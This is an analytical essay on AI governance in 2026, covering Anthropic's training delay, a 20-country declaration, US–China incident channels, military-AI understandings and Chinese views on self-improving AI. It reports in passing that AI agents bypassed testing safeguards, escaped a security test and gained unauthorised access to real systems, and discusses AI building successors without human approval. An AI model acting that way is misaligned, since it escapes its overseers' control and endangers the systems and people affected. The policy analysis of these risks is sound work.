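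A company that warns about a race while taking part in it may be sincerely worried but unwilling to stop until it can see others stop, or it may only be pretending to worry. Sacrifices a company makes alone are better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has made some, including the training delay and the admission of outside evaluators, who had begun work by the end of November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. But Lifland estimates that the delay set Anthropic back by only days of progress, so it shows only that the company will make a small sacrifice.

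### A declaration without the main rivals

On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development.

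They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- Members of the United Nations should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

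The last request comes closest to a deal, because a meeting held when AI reaches a capability threshold could lead to limits. But the signatories proposed no limits and did not say where the thresholds should be.

A day later, Stanciuc (2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) counted 21 signatory countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's upcoming G20 presidency. The signatories had less to lose from limits than the United States or China, since none of them leads in AI development. Their support shows that worry had spread among governments, but it doesn't show that the United States or China would accept limits.

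### The channel agreed in Washington

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week for a three-day summit with Donald Trump. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that they planned a dialogue on AI for November and a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Analysts called the steps useful but saw no major breakthrough. China's one-page statement on the summit gave few details.

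Amodei describes the mechanism as an incident reporting hotline. The term could mean a crisis channel or a commitment to report incidents, but the published accounts describe no obligation to report.

Still, the channel is a change from 2024, when the first official talks in Geneva made no meaningful progress. The White House said the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the American administration's term for all AI, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

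*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that companies and researchers in the two countries also need direct channels for sharing safety information. China has almost 1,000 large language models, so government officials may be among the last to learn that one has escaped a test.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

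The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to address AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain "always" under human control. The article does not mention joint guardrails or military decisions. The two accounts do not contradict each other, but only the American one describes an agreement on either point. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

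The understanding would not slow AI research even if both governments honour it, because it concerns who decides on an attack. A country could keep to it while automating all its AI laboratories. The understanding also did not depend on AI research speeding up, since Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous"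 Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Under the new restrictions, Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, an effort he thought was probably many years behind. An official who believes this has less reason to make concessions, because delay seems to favour the United States.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A verified slowdown would require robust regulation, because Washington would have to control what American companies did with their chips.

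### Bills and voluntary rules in the United States

Some members of Congress want the strict rules that Trump rejects. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban has become law.

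The White House chose voluntary rules, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies at the end of September. Amodei says the accord encourages the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

An American ban on AI self-improvement could help or hinder a deal with China. It would show China that the United States was willing to make a sacrifice, and American inspectors would learn how to enforce such a rule. But if Congress acted alone, the United States would have less to offer in return for Chinese limits. A law that took full effect only once China adopted the same rule would avoid this problem, though American companies would keep automating their research in the meantime.

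### What Chinese officials and developers said

Chinese official publications grew more worried during the year. In June, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (杨, 2026), which appeared in a sister publication of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, described AI as a tool of production with no will of its own. It attributed the fear that machines would replace people to a poor understanding of the technology, and warned that such confusion could lead to strategic mistakes.

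Responding to the Hugging Face attack on *Qiushi*'s website in late July, 钟 treated the loss of control over AI as a real and increasingly recognised risk. 钟 blamed the American preference for market-led development with little attention to safety, and called for faster work on governance but ruled out giving up AI development. 钟 also objected to countries that put their own security above that of others, a common Chinese complaint about export controls.

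In mid-November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (the Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst") and could threaten human survival. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the journal's website on 27 November, repeats the warning and adds that no country can manage such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

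The November *Qiushi* article gives much of its space to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. It does not call for a slowdown. A freeze would preserve the gap between countries, so Chinese officials who share the article's concern might welcome safety rules but reject a limit on progress unless it let China and poorer countries catch up.

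Chinese developers were openly pursuing self-improvement. In September, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies, set out five stages towards it, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Its co-founder Tang Jie called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026).

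jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they would expect less from winning a race than Aschenbrenner does, and would also see less danger in it. This would help explain why they talk about self-improvement so calmly. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for instance, called it "a very plain idea".

Chinese and American proposals overlap on human control of AI self-improvement. At a conference on 20 November, Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed four rules for AI. According to *如何给智能体划边界？* (肖, 2026), one of them is that AI may improve itself but may not approve its own evolution. Amodei likewise objects most to AI systems that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The two governments could make this a shared red line without giving up much, since people still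 set the direction of research in both countries. It would slow research only if the required human approval involved serious scrutiny, because a manager who approved every new model within minutes would satisfy the rule as worded.

### Separating the causes

The hacking incidents had the clearest effect on what people agreed to. The signatories of the September declaration cited the break-ins, and the United States and China set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Martin gives three causes for the shift in public opinion. The first is the Hugging Face attack, the second is an Anthropic report about users who tried to get help with biological weapons, and the third is the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience of AI.

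In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic asked for a verified way to slow down, citing automated research. But it did not delay any training until after the attack. Thorbecke reports that China's official AI safety framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, so at least some Chinese officials had noticed the acceleration.

Dividing the credit further is hard because each cause makes the other more alarming. The Hugging Face attack gave people reason to think a catastrophe was more likely, and faster research gave them reason to think it would do more damage. If their estimates of the likelihood and the damage both doubled, the expected damage would be four times as large, whereas either change alone would only double it. Amodei's fear of a more capable but equally disobedient group of agents combines the two causes.

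The attack would probably have alarmed governments even if AI research had not sped up. OpenAI's agents escaped during a security test, not while they were designing a successor. Faster research may have produced models capable of such an attack sooner, but a slower developer running the same test with the same precautions might have had the same accident a year or two later. This supports the view that visible accidents matter more than the speed of research.

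Trade and other disputes explain the timing of the US–China steps better than either cause does. According to WPLG's *The Latest* (2026), before the September summit Trump wanted China to use its influence with Iran, Xi wanted the US to stop selling arms to Taiwan, and both wanted to prolong a trade truce, which they extended by two months. The summit also dealt with rare earths, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. The two presidents would have met even if AI had not been on the agenda. They may have wanted an AI agreement partly because it was an easy success to announce while the harder disputes remained open. No published account suggests that either side traded an AI concession for something else.

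Domestic politics mostly limited how far these steps could go. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a serious slowdown would affect the whole economy. The November chip restrictions came after spying allegations involving Nvidia had exposed disagreements within the administration over how strict to be, so they are imperfect evidence that fear of Chinese AI was driving policy.

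### How far each step went

The table compares each step with the range of possible agreements. A step can fit more than one position in that range, and the last column gives the closest match.

| Step in 2026 | Place on the range | Position it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for an option to slow down, June | Company support for a verified slowdown, on condition that others join | Speed brings rivals together, though only with verification |
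| Declaration by 20 countries, September | Declaration, with incident reporting as a request | Accidents matter more than speed |
| US–China channel, September | Crisis channel | All three |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary company commitments | Speed does not decide |
| American chip restrictions, November | None, since they are a competitive measure | Speed drives states to race |
| Understanding on military AI, November | Declaration, described only by the American side | Speed does not decide |
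| "Joint guardrails", November | Undefined | Too vague to say |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait, November | One company's private pacing rule | A leader slows down within its lead |

Neither Washington nor Beijing accepted a limit on training, on the use of AI in AI research, or on the pace of progress. The view that speed brings states together can explain why they discussed AI more in 2026 than in 2024, but not yet why they agreed only to a channel and an undefined promise. Its supporters could reply that neither government had seen an intelligence explosion or a fatal AI accident, and that Kennedy and Khrushchev also began with a hotline. The view that speed drives states to race fits the chip restrictions and Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead, but it fits less well with the leading American company's desire to slow down.

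Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they must also decide what happens to their tariff truce. If they define the joint guardrails there, the terms will be more informative than any statement either government made in 2026. Rules on military decisions would not slow the AI race, but even a modest limit on AI systems that build their successors would be the first sign that either government was willing to accept slower progress.
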